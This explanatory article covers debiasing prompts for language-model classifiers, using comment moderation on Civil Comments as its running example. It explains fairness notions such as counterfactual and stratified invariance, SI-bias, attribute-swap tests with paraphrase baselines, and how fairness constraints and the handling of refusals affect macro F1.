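# Debiasing prompts, invariance and predictive accuracy: when fairness instructions lower F1, and why variance across tasks matters

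## What debiasing prompts are and what they are meant to do

A debiasing prompt is a plain-language instruction, added to a language model's input, to be unbiased or to ignore characteristics such as race, gender or religion. People use these prompts when a model sorts texts or makes decisions about people, for instance when it moderates a forum or screens job applications. They hope the model will treat two cases alike when they differ only in a characteristic that shouldn't matter, and otherwise perform as well as before.

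### A language model as a classifier

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a label from a fixed list. To turn the one into the other, the user writes the task into the prompt. The benchmark *BTZSC* (2026) has a typical template: it introduces the model as a text classifier, gives the text, lists the possible labels with a letter before each, and demands exactly one letter in reply. The prediction is the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. As a formula, adapted from *TextReasoningBench* (2026):

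$$\text{label}(x) = \underset{k \in L}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; P_{\theta}\big(k \,\big|\, \text{prompt}(x)\big)$$

Here x is the text, L is the list of labels, k is any label in L, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Changing the prompt does not change θ. The user controls only the wording around the text, and a debiasing prompt adds to that wording.

Comment moderation is a good running example. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, called a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. They released nearly two million comments from Civil Comments, a hosting platform that closed in 2017, along with human ratings. For 450,000 of the comments, annotators also recorded which identities were mentioned.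 Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, report that at least ten people rated each comment, and that a comment counts as toxic if more than half of its raters said it was. About 8% of the comments count as toxic by this rule.

Suppose someone posts "My Muslim neighbours are running the bake sale this year." The post isn't toxic, and replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" doesn't change that. A classifier that flags only the first version is responding to the religion named. Borkan and colleagues point to real models that make this kind of mistake, wrongly associating the names of often-attacked groups, such as "gay" and "muslim", with toxicity. Duchêne and colleagues trained a range of classifiers on the Civil Comments data and found that harmless comments about Muslims were among the hardest for them to distinguish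 from toxic ones.

Those classifiers were purpose-built, but general language models have their own problems. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on harmless comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo called the comment "Yes you are." toxic. Roughly half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o flagged contained no offensive words, so offensive words alone do not explain the errors.

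In the bake-sale example, religion is the protected attribute. The term comes from discrimination law. The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010*, for example, lists nine "protected characteristics", including race, sex, disability, and religion or belief. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely for any characteristic that should not affect the prediction, and often write it as Z. In *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, Cotta and Maddison (2024) used it this way with the Civil Comments data, where Z is either Muslim or Christian. Z describes the comment, not the person who wrote it.

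### Why people prompt instead of retraining

*Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) defines a zero-shot prompt as one with no worked examples, a one-shot prompt as one with a single example, and a few-shot prompt as one with several. A moderator using a zero-shot prompt gives the model only the task and the comment, and nobody has trained the model on labelled comments from this forum.

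Commercial tools now work on this principle. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that each take a developer's written policy and a text to judge under it, then return a verdict and the reasoning behind it. The older method was to train a classifier on thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, but with the new models a developer can add a rule by editing the policy.

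The same convenience explains the appeal of debiasing prompts. Say the moderator notices that the model is harsher on comments that mention Muslims. Retraining might fix this, but *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual obstacles: too little computing power, too little data for the task, no expertise in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), or no access to the model's weights (its parameters). Cotta and Maddison similarly note that only a few rich companies can train or even fine-tune the most capable models. Everyone else needs a method that works at test time, when training is over and the model is in use. Adding a sentence to the prompt is one such method, which anyone can use at almost no cost.

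It isn't the only option, though. Researchers have tried four kinds of intervention that leave the model's weights alone:

- **Plain instructions.** The user adds a sentence telling the model to judge the comment without regard to religion.
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** The user has the model write out its thinking before it gives the label. The request may be general ("Let's think step by step") or may include a reminder to avoid stereotypes.
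- **Rewriting the input.** The comment itself changes. In the out-of-context prompting (OOC) of Cotta and Maddison, the model removes every reference to religion from the comment, writes a randomly chosen religion back in, and only then classifies the result. The user can repeat this several times and take the majority answer.
- **Changing the model's internal activations.** Activations are the numbers that a model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, averaged them over texts about two groups, took the difference as a "direction" for race or gender, and then, while the model ran, shifted its activations along that direction to a neutral midpoint. This requires access to the model's inner workings, which customers of a closed model don't have.

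A debiasing instruction leaves the attribute visible to the model and relies on the model to disregard it, whereas editing the text or the activations is an attempt to remove the attribute. Cotta and Maddison object to instructions because a user who writes "be unbiased" depends on whatever notion of bias the model picked up in training and has no way to inspect it. For a toxic-comment task, that notion might mean ignoring religion or being especially protective of a religious minority, and these two policies produce different labels.

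### How instructions came to look sufficient

In an early attempt in 2021, Zhao and colleagues gave ethical advice in plain language to RoBERTa-large, a model with about 345 million parameters, but its answers became no less biased. The same year, Schick and colleagues found that their models could recognise stereotypes in their own output when prompted to, and that larger models did this better. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) interprets the two results as a sign that model size matters.

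Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested that idea in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), using models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had received varying amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer what it learns. In each of three experiments, the researchers compared the question alone, the question with an instruction to avoid bias, and the question with both that instruction and a round of written reasoning.

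The first experiment used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. A typical question describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The description doesn't contain enough information to tell, so that is the correct answer, and a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. Larger models showed more bias when given no debiasing instruction. Adding one reduced bias, most of all in the largest models. At 175 billion parameters, the instruction cut the bias score by about 43%, and the instruction combined with reasoning cut it by about 84%.

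In the second experiment, built on a test called Winogender, the model filled in a missing pronoun in sentences about people at work, such as a nurse ending a shift. Without added instructions, a model's use of female pronouns tracked the real share of women in each occupation, with a correlation of about 0.6. Instruction and reasoning together brought the correlation in the largest model close to 0. When the prompt instead asked for pronouns that matched the employment statistics, the correlation rose to nearly 1. So the model could follow quite different ideas of fairness, as long as the prompt spelled them out.

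The third experiment gave a messier result. The model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student, given the student's race, sex, test score and grades, and the researchers then switched the race. With the bare question, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend admitting a Black student than an identical white one. With the instruction and reasoning, it was 7 points more likely. The result also depended heavily on the amount of RLHF. With the instruction alone, a lightly trained version of the largest model was 15 points less likely to recommend the Black student, and a heavily trained version was 10 points more likely. The user who types the instruction can't see or set the amount of RLHF.

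Ganguli and colleagues also reported accuracy in an appendix, mainly to check that the bias scores were meaningful. Fairness and accuracy can hardly conflict on the ambiguous BBQ questions, since the unbiased answer is always the correct one. But BBQ pairs each of these with a version that includes the answer, such as the detail that the grandson struggled with the app. Accuracy on those questions stayed high throughout, but it was highest with no instruction and lowest with instruction plus reasoning, the intervention that removed the most bias.

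Most readers took away the main result, that a generic request was enough to reduce bias and worked better in larger models. The researchers had given the models no definition of bias and no hint of how they would measure it. In the paper, they expressed "cautious optimism" and acknowledged that nobody had checked how much small changes in wording would matter.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, then applied the approach to a much wider range of situations. With a language model's help, they wrote 70 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or go on a date. "Yes" was always the good outcome. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic groups, and gave the resulting 9,450 prompts to Claude 2.0, Anthropic's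 model at the time. Their discrimination score compares each group with a 60-year-old white man in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. A score of zero means no difference. If the baseline man has a 50% chance of a yes, a score of +1 means the other person has a 73% chance.

Without intervention, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. Tamkin and colleagues tried adding ten instructions to the prompt. Several brought the discrimination scores close to zero. The two they singled out lowered the average score to about 0.15, and the resulting decisions had a correlation of about 92% with the original ones.

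That last figure is not enough to show that the instructions did no harm. The 70 questions have no right answers, as the paper states, so there was no accuracy to measure. The correlation measures how closely the new decisions follow the old, biased ones. It also misses uniform shifts. If every applicant's probability of a yes dropped by ten points, the correlation would be 100%, even though some people would lose their loans.

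Later studies cast doubt on debiasing prompts. Karvonen and Marks wrote that earlier studies suggested simple anti-bias prompts could eliminate demographic bias in controlled tests, but showed that such prompts fail in more realistic hiring scenarios. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) disputed models' underlying ability to correct themselves, based on behavioural tests and the models' internal states. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) added a debiasing prompt to a task in which models invent characters and found no statistically significant improvement on any dimension of bias.

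### The six instructions

Cotta and Maddison reused six of the ten instructions as the baselines for their own method, on five datasets and with uneven results.

| Name | What the user tells the model | Position in the tests by Cotta and Maddison |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." | After the task |
| Precog | To think first about how to answer "in a way that avoids bias or stereotyping", and to stick to the details given | After the task |
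| Really4x | That it is extremely important that "race, gender, age, and other demographic characteristics do not influence this decision" | Before the task |
| Illegal | The same, with a warning that discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups would have "negative legal ramifications for us" | Before the task |
| Ignore | That the personal details are there only "due to a technical quirk in our system", that using them is illegal, and that the model should decide as if it had a redacted profile | Before the task |
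| Illegal+Ignore | That using demographic details is illegal, that "we could be sued" over discrimination in either direction, and that the decision must match the one for an anonymous profile | Before the task |

The Unbiased prompt uses, word for word, the instruction that Ganguli and colleagues used on BBQ, and Precog was developed from their reasoning condition. Really4x is named after the word "really", which appears four times in the original.

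In Tamkin and colleagues' experiments, the last four instructions in the table came at the end of a question about a person. Cotta and Maddison moved them to the front and reworded Illegal+Ignore, dropping its excuse about a technical fault. They kept Ignore's reference to the profile of "the person above", even in the toxic-comment task, where no person or profile comes before it. A human moderator would work out what was meant, but whether a model does needs testing. The original experiments can't show this because they were all about decisions on people.

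A moderator who pastes one of these sentences into a prompt has to check whether comments about Muslims and comments about Christians now get the same treatment. The moderator also has to check whether the model still catches the toxic comments and leaves the harmless ones alone. A prompt can easily reduce bias while making the model much worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Tamkin and colleagues note that a model can reduce discrimination simply by giving the same output for every input. On Civil Comments, a model that called everything harmless would treat all religions identically and be right about 92% of the time, but it would never catch a toxic comment.

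## Invariance: what it means for a prediction not to depend on a protected attribute

A moderator who wants comments about Muslims and comments about Christians treated the same has to decide what "the same" means. Hiding the attribute from the classifier doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) shows why with an example about car insurance. Suppose that aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. People of one race like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour and ignores race will overcharge them. In a simple linear version of the example, an insurer that uses both race and colour gets the prices right, because race helps it work out how much of the taste for red comes from aggression.

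It is better to ask whether the prediction would change if the protected attribute changed than to ask only whether the classifier sees the attribute.

### Three notions, from strict to loose

Statisticians express such questions in terms of potential outcomes. Let Ŷ be the classifier's prediction and Z the protected attribute. Ŷ(z) is the prediction the classifier would make if someone set the attribute to z. The bake-sale comment has two potential predictions, Ŷ(Muslim) and Ŷ(Christian), and the moderator sees only the one for the comment as posted.

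**Counterfactual invariance** is the strictest notion. For every individual case, all the potential predictions have to agree:

$$\hat{Y}(z) = \hat{Y}(z') \quad \text{for all } z, z', \text{ with probability } 1$$

Kusner and colleagues proposed this standard for decisions about people and called it counterfactual fairness. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

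**Stratified invariance**, the notion that Cotta and Maddison developed, brings in a further variable S that sorts the cases into strata. S might be the true label, so that toxic comments form one stratum and harmless comments another. The prediction is S-stratified invariant to Z if, for every stratum s and every possible label y, the following probability is the same for all values of z:

$$P(\hat{Y}(z) = y \mid S = s)$$

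Within each stratum, the classifier would flag the same share of comments whether they all mentioned Muslims or all mentioned Christians. Individual comments may still change label, as long as the changes cancel out.

**Intervention invariance** requires only that P(Ŷ(z) = y) be the same for every z overall, not within each stratum. If researchers randomly assigned one of two religions to each comment, an intervention-invariant model would flag comments at the same rate for both religions.

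A classifier can satisfy intervention invariance even if changing the religion mentioned in a comment always changes its label. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example, adapted here to comments. The classifier flags half of all comments only in their Muslim version and the other half only in their Christian version, so the flag rate is 50% for both religions. If S records which half a comment belongs to, comparing flag rates within each half reveals the dependence on religion, because the rate is 100% for one religion and 0% for the other.

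The choice of S therefore determines how strong the guarantee is. If S is a constant, there is only one stratum, and stratified invariance is the same as intervention invariance. If S contains all the randomness behind the prediction, each stratum amounts to a single individual, and stratified invariance becomes counterfactual invariance. Choices of S between these two give intermediate guarantees. Stratified invariance implies intervention invariance for any S, because rates that match in every stratum also match on average.

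Cotta and Maddison tested this on GPT-4o mini with invented people. The model read a short paragraph about a person and then answered a question, such as what that person's favourite food was. The attribute was an irrelevant detail, such as a fondness for koalas, which can nudge a model towards answering eucalyptus leaves. Each paragraph also hinted at three background facts with two options each, giving eight possible people. The researchers measured the share of the eight who got the same answer whatever the irrelevant detail. Their rewriting method, OOC, takes a set of background facts, S, as an input. The share generally rose as they put one, two and then all three facts into S, though not steadily in one of the three tasks, and it never reached 100%. A plain instruction to be unbiased produced a higher share than the standard prompt in only one task.

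### How to test for invariance with ordinary data

A dataset normally contains each comment once, with one religion in it. The moderator can compare the flag rate for comments about Muslims with the rate for comments about Christians, but the two sets of comments may differ in other ways, such as how often they are toxic.

An adjustment set is a set of variables that makes the comparison fair. S is an adjustment set if it meets two conditions. First, among comments with the same value of S, the religion mentioned must be as good as random, in the sense that it is unrelated to the potential predictions. Second, every religion under study must occur in every stratum, or there would be nothing to compare. In symbols:

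$$\{\hat{Y}(z)\}_{z} \perp Z \mid S \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 < P(Z = z \mid S = s) < 1$$

The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Lemma 1 of Cotta and Maddison then gives the test: if S is an adjustment set, the prediction is S-stratified invariant to Z exactly when Ŷ ⊥ Z | S. The proof fits on one line, if z and s after the bar are short for Z = z and S = s:

$$P(\hat{Y}(z) = y \mid s) = P(\hat{Y}(z) = y \mid z, s) = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid z, s)$$

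The first step holds because the potential predictions are independent of Z within a stratum. The second holds because Ŷ(z) is the prediction the classifier actually made for comments whose religion is z. The left-hand side is the quantity in the definition and the right-hand side is a rate we can count, so if either stays constant as z varies, the other does too.

Two well-known fairness criteria are special cases of this test. **Demographic parity** is the case where S is empty. The test then requires Ŷ ⊥ Z, so the classifier must flag the same share of comments in each group. **Equalized odds** is the case where S is the true label Y. The test then requires Ŷ ⊥ Z | Y, so the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags must be equal across groups, and so must the share of harmless comments that it wrongly flags.

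Demographic parity and equalized odds can disagree even about a perfect classifier. Suppose religion has no bearing on toxicity, but because of how the data was collected, 20% of the comments about Muslims are toxic and only 10% of those about Christians. A perfect classifier flags comments at those same rates, so it fails demographic parity but passes equalized odds. Here equalized odds gives the right answer, since changing the religion wouldn't change any of the labels.

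The criterion depends on how the data came about. Cotta and Maddison used the true label as S for biographies, reasoning that a person's occupation shapes the text. They also used it for Civil Comments, because they assumed that toxic comments about minorities are over-represented in the data. For product reviews, where the task is to predict whether readers found a review helpful and Z is the reviewer's sentiment, they left S empty.

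Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, worked out three such cases for counterfactual fairness:

- **Faulty labels.** If the police record more of the crimes committed by one race, although the races offend equally, counterfactual fairness coincides with demographic parity.
- **Selection by outcome.** If both illness and social class affect who gets a lab test, and the data cover only people who had one, it coincides with equalized odds.
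- **Selection by inputs.** If a bank has data only on people whose finances and group membership led them to it, it coincides with calibration, which requires a positive prediction to be right equally often in each group.

These results assume that the attribute and the true outcome have no causal link, and that no causal effects cancel out exactly. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2023) adds a practical reason to prefer equalized odds when the label produces the input, as pneumonia produces the shadows on an X-ray. It connects the criterion to a form of robustness, where a model's error stays stable when the data change.

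### SI-bias on a small example

To measure how far a classifier is from stratified invariance, Cotta and Maddison take the largest gap in positive predictions between any two groups in any stratum. If r(s, z) is the share of cases in stratum s with attribute value z that get a positive prediction, then

$$\text{SI-bias} = \max_{s} \Big( \max_{z} r(s, z) - \min_{z} r(s, z) \Big)$$

The invented counts below are for 200 comments, with the true label as S.

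| True label | Religion mentioned | Comments | Flagged as toxic | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Muslim | 50 | 36 | 0.72 |
| Toxic | Christian | 50 | 41 | 0.82 |
| Harmless | Muslim | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Harmless | Christian | 50 | 6 | 0.12 |

The gap is 0.10 among toxic comments and 0.18 among harmless ones, so the SI-bias is 0.18. The classifier flags too few toxic comments about Muslims and too many harmless ones. When toxic and harmless comments are pooled, the gap shrinks to 0.04, because the classifier flags 51 of the 100 comments about Muslims and 47 of the 100 about Christians.

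The smaller figure also depends on the mix of comments. If 8% of comments about each religion were toxic, roughly as in Civil Comments, the same four rates would produce an overall gap of about 0.16, while the SI-bias would still be 0.18. The SI-bias is a rough measure on samples this small, because a single changed label shifts a rate by 0.02. It also records only the size of the largest gap, not which group is treated worse or how many strata have a gap.

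### Where the definition gets difficult

A classifier that labels every comment harmless is useless, but it has an SI-bias of zero for any choice of S and satisfies even counterfactual invariance, the strictest notion.

Fawkes and Evans proved the stronger result that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can use only inputs that the attribute doesn't affect. If the attribute affects every input, only constant functions qualify. "Almost all" here refers to models without special structure, where changing the attribute could turn any input into any other. The bake-sale comment has more structure than that. The religion it mentions is part of the text, but changing that word leaves the neighbours, the sale and the year the same, so a classifier could judge the rest of the sentence and remain invariant without being constant.

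In other texts, the attribute is harder to separate from the rest of the content. A biography may never state a person's gender and still reveal it through a first name or a women's college. Cotta and Maddison define the attribute broadly, instructing the model to hide "every direct or indirect reference to the gender" in biographies, including names. That works for a name, but changing the college may also change the person's education, which an employer could have a legitimate interest in.

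The counterfactual is harder to define for real people. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court rates as high-risk, and ask what it would mean for Bob to be white. He might have been born to different parents who were white, or his own parents might have been white. He might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or a different one, with different schools and jobs. Anthis and Veitch leave the question open. Comment moderation is easier because Z describes the comment, so the counterfactual is an edited text, although the editor still has to decide whether "mosque" should become "church".

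Choosing S is also difficult, because Lemma 1 applies only if S is an adjustment set, and Cotta and Maddison acknowledge that nobody can confirm this from the data without further assumptions or control over how the data arise. In the invented example, the bias is 0.18 if the true label is the right S and 0.04 if S should be empty. Both figures come from the same 200 comments, and collecting more comments wouldn't show which is correct. If raters judge a sentence more harshly because it mentions Muslims, the "true" toxicity label itself depends on religion and is no longer a safe choice for S.

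### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Checking demographic parity requires only counting predictions by group, so it would be convenient if demographic parity guaranteed counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two are more or less equivalent.

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity and vice versa. In the framework of Kusner and colleagues, a fair predictor relies on hidden traits that the protected attribute doesn't influence, such as a law student's underlying knowledge. If these traits have the same distribution in every group, and no one's prediction would change if their group did, then averaging over people gives each group the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity. For the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter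 take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output to be the hidden trait. The output is independent of the attribute, as a hidden trait must be. A second predictor that repeats this output doesn't change when the attribute changes, so it counts as counterfactually fair.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original counterfactual fairness paper, accepts the first half for the simplest kind of causal model but rejects the second, because calling a number a hidden trait doesn't make it a cause.

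Silva's counterexample is easiest to follow with test scores. Suppose scores form a bell curve in each of two groups, and the predictor rescales each person's score to show how far it lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. The results have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Now take someone in group 0 whose result is 2, and ask what it would have been in group 1:

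$$\hat{Y}(1) \mid \hat{Y}(0) = 2 \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(2\rho,\; 1 - \rho^2)$$

The result is normally distributed with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two worlds. If ρ is 1, the result is still 2 and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, the expected result drops to 1. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, so no dataset or experiment can determine ρ.

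Rosenblatt and Witter anticipated part of this. They note that demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once a causal model has been specified, and that their theorem covers the case where one can choose the model. This undermines most of their claim, because a fairness test is worth little if the person running it can pick the causal model afterwards to make the predictor pass. Silva's predictor doesn't affect the equivalences of Anthis and Veitch, because it depends on an exact cancellation, which they rule out by assumption.

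Fawkes and Evans reached a similar conclusion using a different argument. They proved that independence between prediction and attribute does not, by itself, limit how many individual predictions would change if the attribute changed. The flag rates do limit that number. If a classifier flags 8% of comments in either version, then at most 8% are flagged only in the Muslim version and at most another 8% only in the Christian version, so at most 16% of comments change label. In that worst case, every flag depends on the religion named, even though the group totals look fair.

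### Attribute-swap tests and why they need a baseline

A tester can change a person's demographic details in a text and leave everything else the same, which is impossible with a real person's life. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines invariance for language models, in broad terms, as the probabilities of the possible outputs staying roughly the same when only the demographic information in the prompt changes. In an attribute-swap test, the tester replaces "he" with "she" or "Muslim" with "Christian" and runs the model on both versions. The flip rate is the share of these comparisons in which the answer changes.

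Some of the flip rate may not be due to the attribute, because language models also change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how much of the flip rate this sensitivity could explain. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, leaving out those where the patient's gender matters clinically. In one version they swapped all the gendered words. In another they kept the gender and had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of the text as the swap had.

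On a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, the gender swap changed 14.9% of the answers and the paraphrase changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, and chance could easily produce it (p = 0.27). On a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%. That gap is barely statistically significant (p = 0.038), so gender seems to have had some effect of its own. The evidence for a specific gender effect is therefore stronger in the larger model, even though the gender swap changed only about half as many of its answers.

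The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the swap does, because a heavy rewrite would make almost any swap look harmless by comparison. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed text from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%.

Yang and colleagues also repeated an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had found that models' treatment advice was sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons with the paraphrase baseline were significant. All five involved colourful language on the smaller model, and none involved gender. But the repeat used just 100 patient descriptions and a strict correction for multiple tests, so it could have missed modest effects. They also reran the 70 yes-or-no questions by Tamkin and colleagues on two Llama models. None of the 14 demographic differences was significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase,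 although some were as large as 1 in log odds. This test could also have missed modest effects, and Yang and colleagues stress that it doesn't contradict the original result, which concerned a different model.

Flip rates can miss a consistent bias as well as exaggerate one. In 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on two Qwen3 models. Yet the flip rate exceeded the baseline by less than one percentage point, because the models were usually too confident for such a shift to change the answer.

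A 14.9% flip rate is still unacceptable, because counterfactual invariance fails for roughly one patient in seven, whatever the cause. But the paraphrase result changes the likely remedy, since an instruction to ignore gender won't do much for a model that is sensitive to wording in general. It also shows why a flip rate and an SI-bias can support different conclusions about the same model. If the flips go in both directions equally often, the group rates barely change.

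The baseline also has weaknesses. A paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning, particularly in a medical description, which makes the baseline too high. The baseline also doesn't correct for unusual words. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, inserted racial labels into stock sentences and found that many models were more likely to misread neutral or positive sentences as negative when the label was "White". They suspect this happens because writers seldom mention that someone is white, which makes "a White cartoonist" a more unusual phrase than "a cartoonist", and that it has little to do with hostility to white people. An ordinary paraphrase wouldn't reproduce that oddity, so a swap test could exceed the baseline simply because one of its labels is rare.

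## Macro F1, and why invariance can lower it

An invariant classifier can still be useless, so a moderator who tests for invariance also has to test how well it predicts labels. Cotta and Maddison used macro F1 for this because some of their datasets contain far more examples of one label than of the other.

### From precision and recall to macro F1

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor guide when one label is rare, because a model can ignore that label and still score well. Precision and recall look at one label at a time. For the label "toxic", precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the model flags. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number:

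$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of toxic comments the model catches, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of toxic comments it misses. False alarms and misses count equally in F1, even if one matters much more to the forum. The "harmless" label gets its own F1 score, calculated the same way. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so the rare label counts as much as the common one.

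In an invented example, a test set has 200 comments, 20 of them toxic. The moderator runs the model on it before and after adding a debiasing prompt, and compares both results with those of a model that labels every comment harmless.

| | Before the prompt | After the prompt | Everything "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments caught | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Toxic comments missed | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| False alarms | 14 | 8 | 0 |
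| Harmless comments left alone | 166 | 172 | 180 |
| Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| F1 for "toxic" | 0.583 | 0.444 | 0 |
| F1 for "harmless" | 0.943 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| **Macro F1** | **0.763** | **0.695** | **0.474** |

The prompt led the model to make six fewer correct flags and six fewer false alarms, so the number of errors stayed at 20 and accuracy didn't change. Macro F1 fell by about 0.07, entirely because F1 for the toxic class fell.

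Researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different formulas, which Opitz and Burst (2019) compare in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. One is the formula above, which computes F1 for each label and then averages the scores. The other averages precision and recall separately over the labels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the moderation example, the second formula gives 0.770 before the prompt and 0.697 after it, so the choice hardly matters. It matters a great deal when a model heavily favours one label. Opitz and Burst describe a dataset with 100 examples of one class and 10,100 of another, and a model that puts all but 100 of the examples in the smaller class. About 2% of its predictions are right. The average of the two F1 scores is also about 0.02, but the second formula gives 0.505. The gap can approach 0.5, and the two formulas can rank the same two classifiers in opposite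 orders. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, which is what macro F1 means here.

Macro F1 also depends on the mix of labels in the test set. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that people often choose it to treat all classes equally, but that it doesn't strictly do so. Suppose the moderator repeats the test on 100 toxic and 100 harmless comments, and the model catches the same proportion of toxic comments and wrongly flags the same proportion of harmless ones as before. Macro F1 now falls from 0.809 to 0.651, more than twice the earlier drop, although the model's behaviour changed in the same way. Macro recall, the average of the recall scores for each class, falls from 0.811 to 0.678 on both test sets. Part of the difference between F1 losses on two datasets may therefore come from how common each label is.

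### Refusals and "unknown" answers

A model given a warning about discrimination may refuse to label a comment. The rule for scoring missing answers can then hide most of a drop in macro F1. Suppose the model refused to label the twelve comments it no longer flags in the example, six toxic and six harmless.

| Treatment of the 12 refusals | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the test | 0.926 | 0.746 |
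| Count them as errors | 0.870 | 0.694 |
| Count them as "harmless", since the comment stays up | 0.900 | 0.695 |

If the moderator leaves them out, the F1 loss shrinks to less than 0.02 and accuracy rises. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, did leave out refusals and answers they couldn't parse. They checked that these were rare on their own questions, and found that models refused more often on older fairness tests. Some of those refusals may be sensible, such as declining to say whether a particular person should receive an organ, which one older test asks.

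"Unknown" is a different case when it is one of the answers on offer. In BBQ, it is right for the ambiguous questions and wrong for the answerable ones. Accuracy reflects this, but the bias score partly doesn't. Bae, Choi and Lee (2025), in *DeCAP*, use the standard formula for answerable questions:

$$\text{bias score} = 2 \times \frac{\text{answers that fit the stereotype}}{\text{answers other than "unknown"}} - 1$$

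A score of zero means that half of the definite answers fit the stereotype. For ambiguous questions, the score is this result multiplied by the error rate, so each additional "unknown" tends to bring it closer to zero. An "unknown" never counts as a biased answer, whether or not it is correct. A model could answer "unknown" to nine out of ten answerable questions, split the rest evenly between answers that fit the stereotype and answers that go against it, and get a perfect bias score with an accuracy of at most 10%.

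### The cost that no method can avoid

A debiasing method can lower macro F1 for three reasons. The fairness requirement may rule out a perfect score, the model may have lost a shortcut that used to help it, or the method may have impaired the model's ability to do the task. The remedy and the case for using the method depend on which of these happened.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of comments in every group. This makes some errors unavoidable when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of comments that are truly positive. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under demographic parity, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

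The proof is short. Say that 30% of the comments in group A are toxic and 10% of those in group B, and that the model flags a share q of each. If q is 20%, the model flags 20 out of every 100 comments in group A, where 30 are toxic, so it must miss at least 10. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and q, because every missing or surplus flag is an error. Adding up the two groups gives

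$$\text{Err}_A + \text{Err}_B \;\geq\; |0.30 - q| + |q - 0.10| \;\geq\; |0.30 - 0.10| = 0.20$$

At least one group therefore has an error rate of 10% or more. The table shows the best a classifier can do at three values of q, with 100 comments in each group.

| Share flagged in both groups | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.804 |
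| 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.844 |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.867 |

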